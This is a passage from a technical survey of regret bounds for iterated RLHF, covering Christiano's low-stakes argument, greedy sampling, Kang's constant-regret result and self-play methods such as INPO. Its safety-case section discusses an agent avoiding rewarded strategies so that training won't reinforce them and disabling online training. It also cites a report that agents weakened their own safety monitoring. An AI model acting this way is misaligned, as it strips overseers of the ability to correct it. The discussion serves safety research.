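In Christiano's argument, which he gives for k = 1, the learner hands control to an aligned system at later and later points. Here is an example with three decisions.

| Learner makes | Aligned system makes | Expected total utility | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3 | 30 | – |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 29 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 27 | 2 |

The learner's total shortfall is 3, the sum of the drops. Each drop compares two outputs at a single decision, with the same history before it and aligned behaviour after it. If y_t is the learner's output and y*_t is the aligned system's, then in expectation

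U_1(y*_1) − U_T(y_T) = Σ [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)]

The left side is the total shortfall. The intermediate terms on the right cancel because U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) equals U_t(y_t). In both, the learner makes every decision through t and the aligned system makes the rest.

The right side is an ordinary regret, so a no-regret algorithm keeps it small. The usual definition of regret leaves out each decision's effect on later ones, but U_t includes it, so the sum is the true shortfall against a system that was aligned from the start. For this to hold, the training signal has to reflect every long-term consequence of each output.

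### A bound worth having and one that isn't

A coding assistant might make a million suggestions, with retraining after every ten. A bad suggestion wastes at most $1 of a programmer's time, and an aligned assistant's suggestions are worth 20 cents each. If the constant in the bound is 1, the shortfall is at most 1 × 10 × 1,000, or $10,000, which is 5 per cent of the $200,000 in value an aligned assistant would produce.

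Suppose the assistant can also run commands, and one bad command could delete a company's only copy of a database, costing $10 million. The bound rises to $100 billion, and the assistant would have to make 250 quadrillion suggestions before the bound fell below the value of an aligned assistant's work. One such deletion in a million suggestions is a tiny error rate, but it would cost fifty times what all the suggestions were worth.

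A longer delay also weakens the guarantee. If developers retrain after every 1,000 suggestions, the bound in the harmless case becomes $1 million, which is the most the assistant could lose anyway. Part of this is slack in the formula. Treating each batch of k decisions as one round with a stake of ρk gives T/k rounds, and a regret of order

ρk · √(T/k) = ρ√(kT)

With k = 1,000, this comes to about $32,000. The tighter bound per decision is ρ divided by the square root of the number of retrainings, so for a loop of four rounds it is half the maximum loss, however many responses each round contains.

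Christiano points out that developers can evaluate a random fraction of decisions instead of all of them, which multiplies the bound by at most one over that fraction. Evaluating 1 per cent of the suggestions could raise the original $10,000 bound to $1 million, so sparse labelling can use up the whole margin.

### What is proved and what Christiano argues informally

The √T bound is a theorem if the loss is convex, the aligned comparator stays fixed and developers can compute the utilities U_t exactly. Training a language model meets none of these conditions, but Christiano has an informal argument for each.

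- **Convexity.** Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts parameters in small steps and may not find the best ones. Christiano argues that this holds back aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparator is the best model that training can find. A workable alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He considered the experiments he knew of broadly consistent with this view and was prepared to change his mind.
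- **A fixed comparator.** Christiano wants to compare each model with an aligned version of itself, which changes as the model improves. He expects similar methods to give bounds of this kind. He would also accept a comparison with the most capable aligned model at the end of training, though he thinks that would be harder to prove.
- **Exact utilities.** Some consequences of a decision appear only years later. Christiano settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people know at the time.

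The convexity argument gives some reason to think that aligned systems can compete with unaligned ones, but little indication of how many errors either will make. If gradient descent can't learn aligned behaviour, the best learnable model is misaligned too, so low regret against it gives little assurance of alignment.

For a reward model, exact utilities are the most demanding condition, since its scores stand in for U_t. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give a version of the bound that allows for an imperfect objective:

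order of ρk√T + ρε′T

Here ε′ is the share of decisions that a system may still get wrong after training has met its own criterion for success. In the harmless coding example, an ε′ of 1 per cent makes the second term $10,000 after a million suggestions, the same as the first. After 100 million suggestions, the first term is $100,000 and the second is $1 million. Like modelling error, the second term does not go away with more retraining.

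Christiano also warns that low stakes do not guarantee safety, because even if strong safeguards make every large change slow, conditions can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that nobody understands.

### Runs of failures and the end of updates

In an online discussion of Christiano's research agenda, a critic asked whether low regret during training protects a system after release. If training had already used up all the regret the bound allows, the system could make few further errors, whatever it encountered. Christiano agreed with the logic but thought there was no hope of meeting the condition, because developers would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make.

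The critic then pointed out that if the regret so far is 1,000 below the bound, the model can get the next 1,000 questions completely wrong without violating the bound. Christiano accepted this and replied that a developer who needs one good answer can run the task 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of training. This works if failed attempts matter little and someone can recognise a good answer, but not if the first failure does serious damage.

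The bound also covers only decisions made while learning continues. Christiano said that a system that stops learning at deployment could perform arbitrarily badly until developers add corrective data, and that doing so is generally impossible for a catastrophic failure. The critic worried that the system might incur the regret the bound still allowed at that point, when human feedback would be far too slow to keep up with AI systems. Christiano agreed that this could happen, as it could with any machine learning system.

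This matters for iterated RLHF because developers often finish the last round before release. The guarantee then covers only the responses people labelled during training, not those users receive. If users' questions later change so that the frozen model errs on 5 per cent of them, it will keep making errors at that rate for as long as it stays in use. Past performance is good evidence about a frozen model only if later questions resemble earlier ones, and the online argument was appealing because it didn't need that assumption.

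Christiano's plan for rare failures is to use a learner with good average performance to find inputs on which a given model behaves badly. If the learner fails 10 per cent of the time, developers lose 10 per cent of their tests, which is much less serious than a model that fails catastrophically on 10 per cent of inputs. The critic objected that the learner could do well on average across many models and still miss the flaws of the one in use. Christiano answered that roughly half of its tasks would involve the current model, so missing that model's flaws would greatly lower the learner's average. Developers could also freeze a model that seemed sound and spend much longer searching it for flaws.

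However, repetition helps only if training can produce a searcher that finds the flaw. Christiano concedes that if it can't, his approach has no other solution.

A second critic doubted that averages capture what people want from a system. One wrong character can crash a program, and many small decisions can fail together from a shared cause. Christiano proposed judging each decision by its marginal effect and leaving the difficult cases to the overseer who assigns the rewards. If a prize requires three correct steps and the system currently gets none right, correcting one step has no marginal effect. The overseer could still reward that step, expecting the system to improve with training. U_t would reward the step automatically, because it is defined on the assumption that later decisions are aligned, but an overseer can only estimate U_t.

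### Bounds that assume an accurate model of people

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of alignment, identified another weakness in a regret bound that assumes realizability, which here means that the AI's prior contains an accurate model of its user's beliefs. If those beliefs are too complex to model, the bound guarantees nothing, although the AI may still have learned enough about the user to exploit some of them. Kosoy worries that an AI could be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe without being able to recognize that it shouldn't.

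Kosoy therefore proposed a second requirement. For any future event, if the AI acts until the event happens and an ideal policy then takes over, the outcome should be about as good as if a safe default policy had acted until then instead. Like U_t, this test uses a handover to ideal behaviour, and an AI fails it by destroying options a better successor would need, even if it does no immediate harm. An AI without a good model of its user could meet the requirement by taking only actions that the user's tested answers show to be safe, and otherwise following the default.

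One commenter compared this to attainable utility preservation, a method that discourages an AI from changing its ability to achieve other goals. Kosoy replied that the method is a particular way to modify a learning algorithm, while the new requirement is a standard that any algorithm either meets or fails. Kosoy was less sure that an AI could meet it if people need to hear debates before they can judge. The AI could verify a person's answer, but could never be certain that no rebuttal would change it.

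Christiano's bound does not require a correct model, but he agreed that a separate argument is needed to show that at least one model in the class performs well.

### A safety case that relies on retraining

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, apply the low-stakes argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

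Training uses debate, in which AI systems argue about an answer and earn rewards from a simulated human judge. During deployment, developers use debate to evaluate every action the agent takes, and they retrain the agent every k steps. A separately trained checker then debates the finished paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

This argument requires much more from online training than collecting new labels. Developers have to show that they retrain often enough, that updates reach every copy of the model and that staff follow the protocol. They also need evidence that the agent is not avoiding highly rewarded strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this, and they conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

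Their last step compares the number of bad actions that sabotage would need with the number the agent is expected to take. If it takes 10,000 actions in a run and has an average error rate of 0.1 per cent, the expected number is ten. But the errors may not be spread evenly across runs. Over 1,000 runs, the same rate allows 10,000 errors, which could all fall in one run. Retraining can break up such a cluster only if k is well below the number of actions that sabotage requires.

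*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system at deployment and paying too little attention to hazards over its whole life. In the debate sketch, developers partly address this by continuing to train the system, but they must then protect the training process itself. Buhl and colleagues note that developers may need evidence that the agent won't disable online training. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents running on OpenAI's models weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, so developers can't assume that such protections will hold.

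If an agent disables retraining, k has no upper limit and the bound no longer applies. Developers can still limit the damage if they can stop the agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The model makes no decisions during a pause, so k stops growing however long the repair takes.

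## The qualified case: fast learning when the reward model can be exactly right

The bound for pooled refitting holds even when the reward class is misspecified. Other theoretical work assumes realizability, meaning that the class contains the true reward r*. This assumption probably never holds exactly for human preferences, but it lets theorists bound performance regret directly.

The bounds on total regret improved from order √T in 2023 to order log T in 2025, and a 2026 result keeps total regret below a constant however long the loop runs. But the constants in the newer bounds can be so large that the better rate has no practical meaning.

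### From √T to log T

Xiong and colleagues gave the first provably efficient algorithm for online RLHF with a KL penalty. It needs on the order of 1/ε² comparisons to come within ε of the best penalised policy, which corresponds to a total regret of order √T. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) traces this rate to a loose step in earlier analyses, which bounded each round's shortfall by the size of the error in the estimated reward and discarded the remaining KL terms.

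Those terms make a large difference. If π* is the best penalised policy, the exponential formula for π* gives the shortfall exactly:

J(π*) − J(π_t) = (1/η) · KL(π_t ‖ π*)

Near π* this quantity grows with the square of the reward error. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, one is truly better by 1 point, and η = 1. A reward model that puts the difference at 1.2 points leads to a shortfall of 0.0037. If it puts the difference at 1.1 points, the shortfall is 0.00095, so halving the error removes about three quarters of the shortfall.

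A reward estimate based on t labels typically has an error of order 1/√t. If each round's shortfall is proportional to that error, the total shortfall after 10,000 rounds is about 199 units, compared with about 9.8 if it is proportional to the squared error. In these theorems, each round is a single comparison followed by a refit, so T counts labels and is far larger than the number of times developers retrain a language model.

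Zhao and colleagues' algorithm adds an exploration bonus to the estimated reward of each response. The bonus is large if reward models that agree on the past data still disagree about that response. With high probability the estimate plus the bonus is at least the true reward, so the policy moves toward responses that might be good. Regret is then of order

η · d · log(N·T)

where N is the number of reward models in the class and d is its eluder dimension, which measures how often new responses can still surprise a learner that has fitted all earlier ones. For a reward that is linear in a fixed set of features, d is roughly the number of features times log T.

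The learner in this theorem observes a numerical reward for each response instead of a preference, although Zhao and colleagues expect the result to extend to comparisons. The bonus is also hard to compute for models as complicated as neural networks.

### Why ordinary sampling explores

Developers don't usually add such a bonus. They fit a reward model and train against it unchanged, which theorists call greedy sampling. This is risky in most learning problems, because a learner that always picks the option it currently rates highest may never try a better one that it underrates.

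Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that greedy sampling also achieves logarithmic regret with a KL penalty. Their algorithm draws one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, as in the mixed pairs of the pooled-refitting bound. The penalty prevents the policy from abandoning any response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exponential formula keeps every response's probability between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under the reference policy.

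At η = 2, a response that the reference policy gives 1 per cent of the time still appears, on average, at least once in about 740 samples, even if the reward model gives it the lowest possible score. Labellers will therefore see it and correct the score. At η = 10, the guaranteed minimum is only once in 2.2 million samples.

Because this guarantee is weak at large η, the proof gives a looser bound for greedy sampling. The shortfall depends on reward errors under a policy between π_t and π*, while the labels come from π_t. Converting errors under one policy to errors under the other introduces a factor of up to e^(2η). Zhao and colleagues avoid this factor by adding a bonus, which lets them express the shortfall in terms of errors on π_t's own responses. The main theorem of Wu and colleagues gives the factor for greedy sampling as e^η, but their detailed proof gives 4η·e^(2η+1).

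| Tilt η | Factor with a bonus (η) | Factor for greedy sampling (4η·e^(2η+1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80 |
| 3 | 3 | 13,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 53 billion |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, since the first comes from numerical rewards and leaves out a constant. Wu and colleagues don't know whether the exponential factor is inherent to greedy sampling or comes from a weakness in their proof.

By a standard inequality, the reference policy's shortfall is at most η/8 per round, and it can't exceed 1. With a million candidate reward models and 95 per cent confidence, the greedy bound falls below the smaller of these limits only after about 17,000·d comparisons at η = 1, and after more than 2 trillion·d at η = 10. Until then, the theorem doesn't rule out that training did worse than keeping the reference policy.

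In simulations by Wu and colleagues, regret was only slightly higher with greedy sampling than with a bonus. The simulations used six possible responses, a reward linear in five-dimensional prompts and responses, and η = 1.

The theorem also gives little reason to retrain. Wu and colleagues prove a companion result for a learner that collects all its labels in advance. If both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, it comes within ε of π* after

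6η · e^(2η+1) · log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. This has the same exponential factor as the bound for the online loop, and the eluder dimension has gone. At η = 1 and ε = 0.01, a single batch of about 200,000 comparisons is enough. If the class contains the true reward, enough data from the reference policy eventually identify it, and the proof gives the loop no credit for sampling more useful responses along the way.

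### Constant regret for the top-ranked response

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) evaluates the single response that the current reward model ranks highest, rather than the policy's random samples. Regret in each round is how far that response's true reward falls below that of the best response. Under this measure, the total regret of greedy sampling stays below a constant, however many rounds the loop runs.

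A reward model can have no regret of this kind while its policy still has regret under the KL-penalised measure. In the example with two responses, the model that estimates the difference at 1.2 points ranks the right response first, but its policy loses 0.0037 in every round. The loss in such cases comes from errors in the size of the reward differences, which the new measure ignores as long as the top response is correct. Kang attributes the remaining logarithmic regret to the policy's deliberate randomness, but that isn't quite right, because π* is random too and a policy that matches it has no shortfall.

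"Best response" means the best response the reference policy can produce. Formally, this excludes very little, because a language model assigns almost every text some tiny probability. But a response that the reference policy produces once in a billion samples has almost no influence on the labels, and if the best response is that rare, the constant in the bound becomes enormous.

Kang's proof needs two conditions on the reward class. First, the class must be compact, which here means that for any desired accuracy, a finite list of its reward models approximates all the others. Second, for every reward in the class, the best response to almost every prompt must be unique and score at least a fixed gap Δ above the runner-up. The proof has four steps.

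1. A reward model that ranks the wrong response first must be off by at least Δ/2 on one of the two responses involved. Together with compactness, this leaves only finitely many different rules for choosing the top response. A reward model's regret per round is therefore either zero or above some fixed positive level.
2. Only the true reward has the lowest possible log loss on responses from the reference policy. By compactness again, every reward model with positive regret has an excess loss of at least some γ₀ > 0 on those responses.
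3. The labels come from the current policy instead, in slates of K responses from which a person picks a favourite. If rewards lie between −B and B, each response keeps at least e^(−2ηB) of its reference probability. The excess loss on these slates is therefore at least γ = e^(−2ηBK)·γ₀.
4. As labels accumulate, the observed losses come close to their expected values for all reward models at once. The chance that the refit after t rounds picks a model with positive regret is at most 2N·e^(−ct), where N is now the length of a finite list that approximates the class and c is proportional to γ².

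These probabilities shrink geometrically, so their sum over all rounds is finite. For example, with N = 1,000 and c = 0.01, the expected number of rounds in which the reward model ranks the wrong response first for some prompts is at most about 860, even if the loop never ends. The fourth step also applies directly to the last reward model, whereas a guarantee about the average over rounds does not.

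For pairs of responses, the same bound holds for online direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to preference labels without a separate reward model. Kang shows that if each fit is exact, the two methods produce the same policies.

### How large the constant is

The number of rounds in Kang's bound is proportional to 1/c, so it grows like e^(4ηBK). With ηB = 5 and pairs of responses (K = 2), this factor is e^40, or about 2.4 × 10^17. With the other terms included, 1/c is about 2 × 10^24 if B = 1 and γ₀ is 0.01 nats.

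Part of this comes from the proof technique. Kang uses a general inequality that needs on the order of 1/γ² labels to detect a loss gap of γ. Wu and colleagues use the likelihood ratio between two reward models, which needs only about 1/γ. The source of the pairs also matters, since only responses from the current policy lose coverage. With these changes, the third and fourth steps give the following exponential factors for ηB = 5.

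| Source of the two responses | Kang's inequality | Likelihood-ratio argument |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | 2.4 × 10^17 | 490 million |
| One from each policy | 490 million | 22,000 |
| Both from the reference policy | 1 | 1 |

According to these bounds, it is best never to collect labels on samples from the trained policy. This is because the proof uses the lower limit on the ratio, which shows how rare a response can become. It doesn't use the upper limit, even though retraining helps by making some responses more common. In the earlier example of an overrated feature, training raised the number of informative comparisons from about two to 83 in every thousand. Because the theorem leaves out this effect, it can't predict how fast a real loop learns.

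The bound is far from actual behaviour in Kang's simulation, which repeats the six-response setup of Wu and colleagues, again with one response from each policy, and runs 200 comparisons at tilts (η) of 1, 2 and 3. Regret was close to zero before the hundredth comparison. Total regret averaged 7.5 at η = 1, 5.9 at η = 2 and 5.5 at η = 3. It did not rise with the tilt, although the exponential factor in the bound rises more than 100,000-fold from η = 1 to η = 3.

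However, the simulated problem was easy. Kang searched through candidate problems and accepted the 47th, in which the best response led by at least 0.27 points on all 20,000 test prompts. When prompts vary continuously, the best response can change only where two responses tie, so a lead that wide on so many random prompts suggests that one of the six responses was best almost everywhere. A harder case with a minimum lead of 0.02 also levelled off. Kang tested no language models and warns against reading the result as a claim about production-scale training.

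The gap condition is a more serious restriction than the constant because it applies to every reward in the class, not just the true one. Neural networks of one architecture normally form a connected family, so a series of small parameter changes can turn any reward model into any other. By the first step of the proof, none of these small changes can alter the best response if every reward has a gap of Δ. All the reward models in the family would therefore agree on the best response, and there would be nothing to learn. Kang's simulation violates the condition because the learner can choose a reward that scores all six responses equally.

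The argument can still work if only the true reward has a gap. Any model within Δ/2 of the truth then ranks the right response first, and compactness gives every other model a positive excess loss. But the constant now depends on which reward is true, and it has no upper limit across the class. Even this version needs a unique best response. Kang defends the gap by arguing that people judge close pairs unreliably and that developers can often ignore imperceptible differences. For text, that would mean merging paraphrases of an answer into one response, which ordinary reward models don't do.

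### When exploration has to be deliberate

Greedy sampling explores little when the tilt is large. Li and Yan (2025) note in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, worked best with penalty weights of about 0.01 to 0.02, which correspond to η between 50 and 100. If the highest and lowest rewards differed by one point, a response with the lowest reward could keep as little as 2 × 10^(−22) of its reference probability at η = 50. The learner would then need another exploration method to sample that response.

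Several algorithms, including VPO (value-incentivized preference optimization) and XPO (exploratory preference optimization), explore through optimism. Among the reward models that fit the labels well, they favour one that predicts a large improvement over a fixed comparison policy, and they train against that model. XPO builds the optimism into the DPO loss, so it doesn't have to compute a separate bonus for each response. Li and Yan show that both algorithms can still collect the wrong comparisons.

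VPO draws both responses from the current policy. In Li and Yan's example, response A is worth 1 point, B and C are worth nothing, and the comparison policy mostly gives A. If the first pair leaves out A, the optimistic reward model gives A the lowest score and B or C the highest, because those scores maximize the predicted improvement over the comparison policy. VPO then keeps comparing B with C, which provides no information about A. When η times the highest allowed reward is 10, the shortfall has at least a 16 per cent chance of staying above half a point for about 11,000 comparisons.

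XPO avoids this by drawing one response from the reference policy, but a poor reference policy makes those comparisons uninformative. Suppose the reference policy almost always gives a bad answer and gives each of two good answers once in a thousand samples. Both good answers beat the bad one nearly every time, so the labels don't show which good answer is better. If the better one is worth 10 points more than the bad answer and 2 points more than the other good one, Li and Yan's result allows a stall of 1,000 comparisons. The lower bound is modest because it guarantees only a shortfall of at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1 in 64. But the earlier experiments with mixed pairs stalled in the same way once the policy beat the initial model in most comparisons.

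Li and Yan's remedy is to let the comparison policy improve with the learner. Each new pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, and the optimistic reward model promises an improvement over the current policy. The regret of this algorithm is of order

T^((1+η)/(1+2η))

with constants that grow only polynomially in the number of responses and the size of the rewards. The exponent is 0.67 at η = 1 and approaches 0.5 as η grows. This is a much slower rate than log T, and Li and Yan conjecture that a slower rate is the unavoidable price of removing the exponential constants.

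That tradeoff can be worthwhile. At η = 10, with rewards between 0 and 1 and all other terms ignored, the logarithmic bound for greedy sampling becomes the smaller of the two only after roughly 10^24 comparisons. However, Li and Yan's theorem covers a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses, and its constants include the square of the number of responses. That square is 25 for a multiple-choice question with five options, but it is far larger for a 100-word answer, because the list contains every possible text of that length.

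## The case from zero-sum games: averaged play against a reward or a rival policy

The averaged-play theorem applies when training is a zero-sum game between two no-regret players. In one design, a policy imitates an expert while an opponent looks for a reward under which the policy does worse than the expert. In another, two policies compete for the approval of the same judges, and developers need no reward model.

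### Imitating an expert under every reward

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, study a learner that can watch an expert but doesn't know the true reward. They assume the reward is a weighted average of k known features. In their game, one player chooses a policy and the other chooses the weights that make the expert outscore that policy by the most.

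For a policy π and a reward r, the expert's lead is

L(π, r) = average r over the expert's responses − average r over π's responses

The reward player tries to raise L and the policy player tries to lower it. In round t, the reward player picks r_t with a no-regret algorithm, and developers then train π_t against r_t. Suppose that π_t always scores within δ of the expert under r_t, and that the reward player's average regret is at most ε. Then for every reward r in the class,

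L(averaged policy, r) = average of L(π_t, r) ≤ average of L(π_t, r_t) + ε ≤ δ + ε

The equality holds because a mixture's score is the average of its members' scores. The first inequality is the regret bound, so no fixed reward in the class would give the policies a much larger average shortfall from the expert than r_1, …, r_T did. If the class contains the true reward r*, the averaged policy is at most δ + ε worse than the expert under r*, even though r* remains unknown. If the closest reward in the class differs from r* by at most e on any response, the shortfall is at most δ + ε + 2e.

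An example with two features shows why the theorem needs the average.

| | Accuracy | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Policy A | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Policy B | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 60 per cent A, 40 per cent B | 0.84 | 0.64 |

When the learner plays B, the reward player shifts weight toward accuracy, where B is worse than the expert. Once accuracy has more than 60 per cent of the weight, A scores higher and the learner switches. The reward player then shifts weight back toward politeness. The learner never stops switching, but over many rounds it plays A about 60 per cent of the time, and that mixture beats the expert on both features.

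Syed and Schapire point out that at least one policy in the mixture also meets the guarantee by itself. In the example, that policy is A if people care only about accuracy and B if they care only about politeness. A developer who doesn't know the true reward can't tell which one to deploy.

The bound has no coverage constant, because it compares the expert's own responses with the policy's own responses. This is an advantage over the bound for pooled refitting, but the guarantee is only relative to the expert. The policy can do better than the expert if the signs of the features are known in advance, as in the example, where more accuracy and more politeness are always good.

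The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of k. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* gave a regret bound for weights of this kind, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates a sharper textbook version, in which the average regret over N options is at most √(ln N / 2T) times the range of the losses. If each feature lies between −1 and 1, the expert's lead has a range of 4. The bound then falls to 0.1 after about 5,500 rounds with 1,000 features, and after twice as many with a million.

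A neural network reward is much harder to handle than a weighted sum of features. It could memorise a few thousand expert answers and score everything else low, so the expert would have a large measured lead over any policy that didn't repeat those answers word for word. The guarantee therefore requires a reward class simple enough for the available demonstrations.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, extend the game to tasks with K steps. If the learner finds an ε-equilibrium of the game with payoffs averaged over steps, its total reward is at most 2Kε below the expert's. This bound grows linearly with K, whereas the bound for plain imitation grows with K² because errors compound. However, the learner's problem is harder than in plain imitation because it has to consider how each action affects all later steps. With 10 actions and 20 steps, there can be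 10^20 sequences to search, compared with 200 separate choices when the learner only copies actions in given situations.

Swamy and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots also suggest that updating the reward matters. They found that the performance of SQIL, an earlier method that gives a fixed reward for matching the expert's data, could collapse during training. Their own method, which keeps lowering the reward on behaviour that earlier policies produced, did not collapse on the tasks they tested.

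Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the two ways such a game can end. Either the judge has a test that the imitator can't pass, or some mixture of the imitator's strategies passes every test. The first happens when the policy can't reach the expert's level under some reward. The δ in the bound then stays large, and more rounds don't help.

### Why ordinary RLHF is a different game

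The proof uses the reward player's regret measured in L, the expert's lead. An RLHF reward model instead has low regret in its log loss on preference labels, and low regret in either quantity does not imply low regret in the other.

Suppose the policy has started to give a response z that the expert never gives and labellers have never seen. One reward model scores z at 3 and another scores it at −3, but both have the same log loss on all existing labels, so a learner has no prediction regret whichever it picks. In the imitation game, however, scoring z at −3 instead of 3 raises the expert's lead by 6 points. An adversary would therefore pick −3, and the policy would have no incentive to give z.

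In iterated RLHF, people supply the correction by labeling z in the next round. The averaged-play theorem doesn't cover this process, which can work well under the conditions described by the bound for pooled refitting.

### Putting an adversary back

Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, change the reward model's objective to restore the conflict. Their method, SPAC, fits a reward model, which they call a critic, by minimising

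average score of the policy's responses − average score of reference responses + λ · (log loss on preference labels)

The policy is trained to raise the same quantity. The log loss does not depend on the policy, so including it in the payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing the policy's incentives. The critic scores the policy's responses as low as the labels allow, and λ sets how closely its scores must fit the labels. In the example above, lowering the score of z does not increase the log loss until somebody labels z.

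This is the opposite of the optimism in VPO and XPO, which favour reward models that predict a large improvement. Those algorithms can test the prediction with new labels. SPAC uses a fixed set of comparisons, so if its policy moved toward an overrated response, no new label would correct the error. Ji and colleagues note that unless the data cover far more than the best policy's responses, policies trained against the best-fitting reward model can fail in this way, with a shortfall that does not shrink as the data grow.

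The output of their theoretical algorithm is the averaged policy. Its shortfall against the best policy has two main parts. One shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, provided that the class contains the true reward and the data cover the best policy. The other is the policy's regret, at most about

2.8 · R · √(D/T)

if rewards lie between −R and R and D is the KL divergence of the best policy from the starting policy. With D = 20 nats and three rounds, this comes to about 7R, although no policy can fall short by more than 2R.

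Ji and colleagues ran three rounds of SPAC on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with 60,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. The average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 60.1 to 63.1 after the first round, 64.4 after the second and 64.5 after the third. DPO reached 62.0. SPIN, a self-play method that corresponds to SPAC with λ near zero, peaked at 62.7 after one round and fell to 60.6 after three. Keeping the label term therefore seems to have helped, but the experiment provides little evidence about the theorem, because Ji and colleagues tested the policy from each round instead of the mixture and replaced part of the objective with a smoother version so that a small λ would work.

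### Competing for the judges' approval

Fitting a reward model assumes that people's preferences come from a single score for each response. Group preferences can violate this even when every individual is consistent. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use an old example with three answers and three groups of people. Suppose the groups have these sizes:

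- 40 per cent rank the answers A, B, C.
- 35 per cent rank them B, C, A.
- 25 per cent rank them C, A, B.

Then 65 per cent prefer A to B, 75 per cent prefer B to C and 60 per cent prefer C to A. No reward can represent this cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself. Pásztor and colleagues show that the outcome of ordinary RLHF depends on which pairs people compared. If the data only compare A with B and B with C, the fitted reward favours A. Without any comparisons of A and B, it favours B.

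Self-play treats the preferences themselves as the payoff. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers a response from π to one from π′. One player tries to raise this probability and the other tries to lower it. At the equilibrium both use the same policy π*, and for every rival π,

P(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2

Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many responses. The game is symmetric, so its value is one half, and by the minimax theorem some policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. In the example, π* gives A 50 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent. Each answer then wins against π* exactly half the time, so no rival policy has an advantage.

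Researchers usually add a KL penalty with tilt η for each player, and the guarantee then applies to the penalised win rate.

Some evidence suggests that comparing responses directly also gives more accurate labels. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise model, which sees both responses at once, from the same 8-billion-parameter model and data. On held-out reasoning comparisons, the pairwise model was 94.8 per cent accurate and the reward model 87.8 per cent. On ordinary chat, the two were almost equal. Preference cycles are unlikely to explain a gap on reasoning tasks, where one answer is often right, so part of the benefit may come from seeing the responses side by side.

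### Iterative Nash Policy Optimization

The obvious way to play this game is to train each new policy to beat the last one. In the example, that leads from A to C, then to B, then back to A, and the learner has the same trouble as follow-the-leader. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, prevent these jumps by keeping each policy close to its predecessor. With step size α, their update is

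π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − α/η) · π_ref(y)^(α/η) · exp(α · P(y ≻ π_t))

Responses that often beat the current policy become more likely, and the middle factor pulls the policy back toward the reference. Without the KL penalty, the middle factor disappears and the update is ordinary exponential weights.

Computing the update directly would require the win rate of every possible response. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, INPO, avoids this by sampling pairs from π_t, collecting one label per pair and fitting the new policy by least squares. For each pair, the target is a rise of α/2 in the log-odds of the winner over the loser, apart from the pull toward the reference. Individual labels are noisy, but they prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is exactly π_{t+1}. The proof depends on drawing both responses from π_t, so that each is a fair sample of the policy the other is compared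 against.

The averaged policy's distance from equilibrium is then at most of order

max(B/η, 1) · √(D/T)

where B limits how far any log-probability moves from the reference and D is the largest KL divergence from the starting policy. Zhang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the last policy, which relies on the KL penalty. Both results assume exact updates, as if the developers had unlimited labels in each round.

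The INPO experiments, published in 2025, ran three rounds on a model based on Llama-3-8B, with other models as judges. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own, and the benchmark adjusts the win rate for length. The starting model's win rate was 16.0 per cent. With labels from a pairwise preference model, INPO reached 42.6 per cent and iterated DPO reached 28.5. With labels from a Bradley–Terry reward model, INPO reached 37.6 per cent and iterated DPO reached 28.3. Most of INPO's lead therefore did not depend on preferences that a reward model can't express.

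These are good results for three rounds, but the theorem doesn't explain them. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight responses, used a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst, and trained on that pair. Such pairs are not plain samples from π_t, so the proof that the fit recovers the intended update no longer holds. They also deployed the last policy rather than the average, and after three rounds the worst-case bound is too loose to be informative.

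### How many rounds self-play needs

The bound is easiest to calculate without the KL penalty. In self-play, π_t meets a copy of itself, so its win rate in every round is exactly one half. A fixed rival π would have won with probability P(π ≻ π_t). The learner's average regret against that rival is therefore

average of P(π ≻ π_t) − 1/2 = P(π ≻ averaged policy) − 1/2

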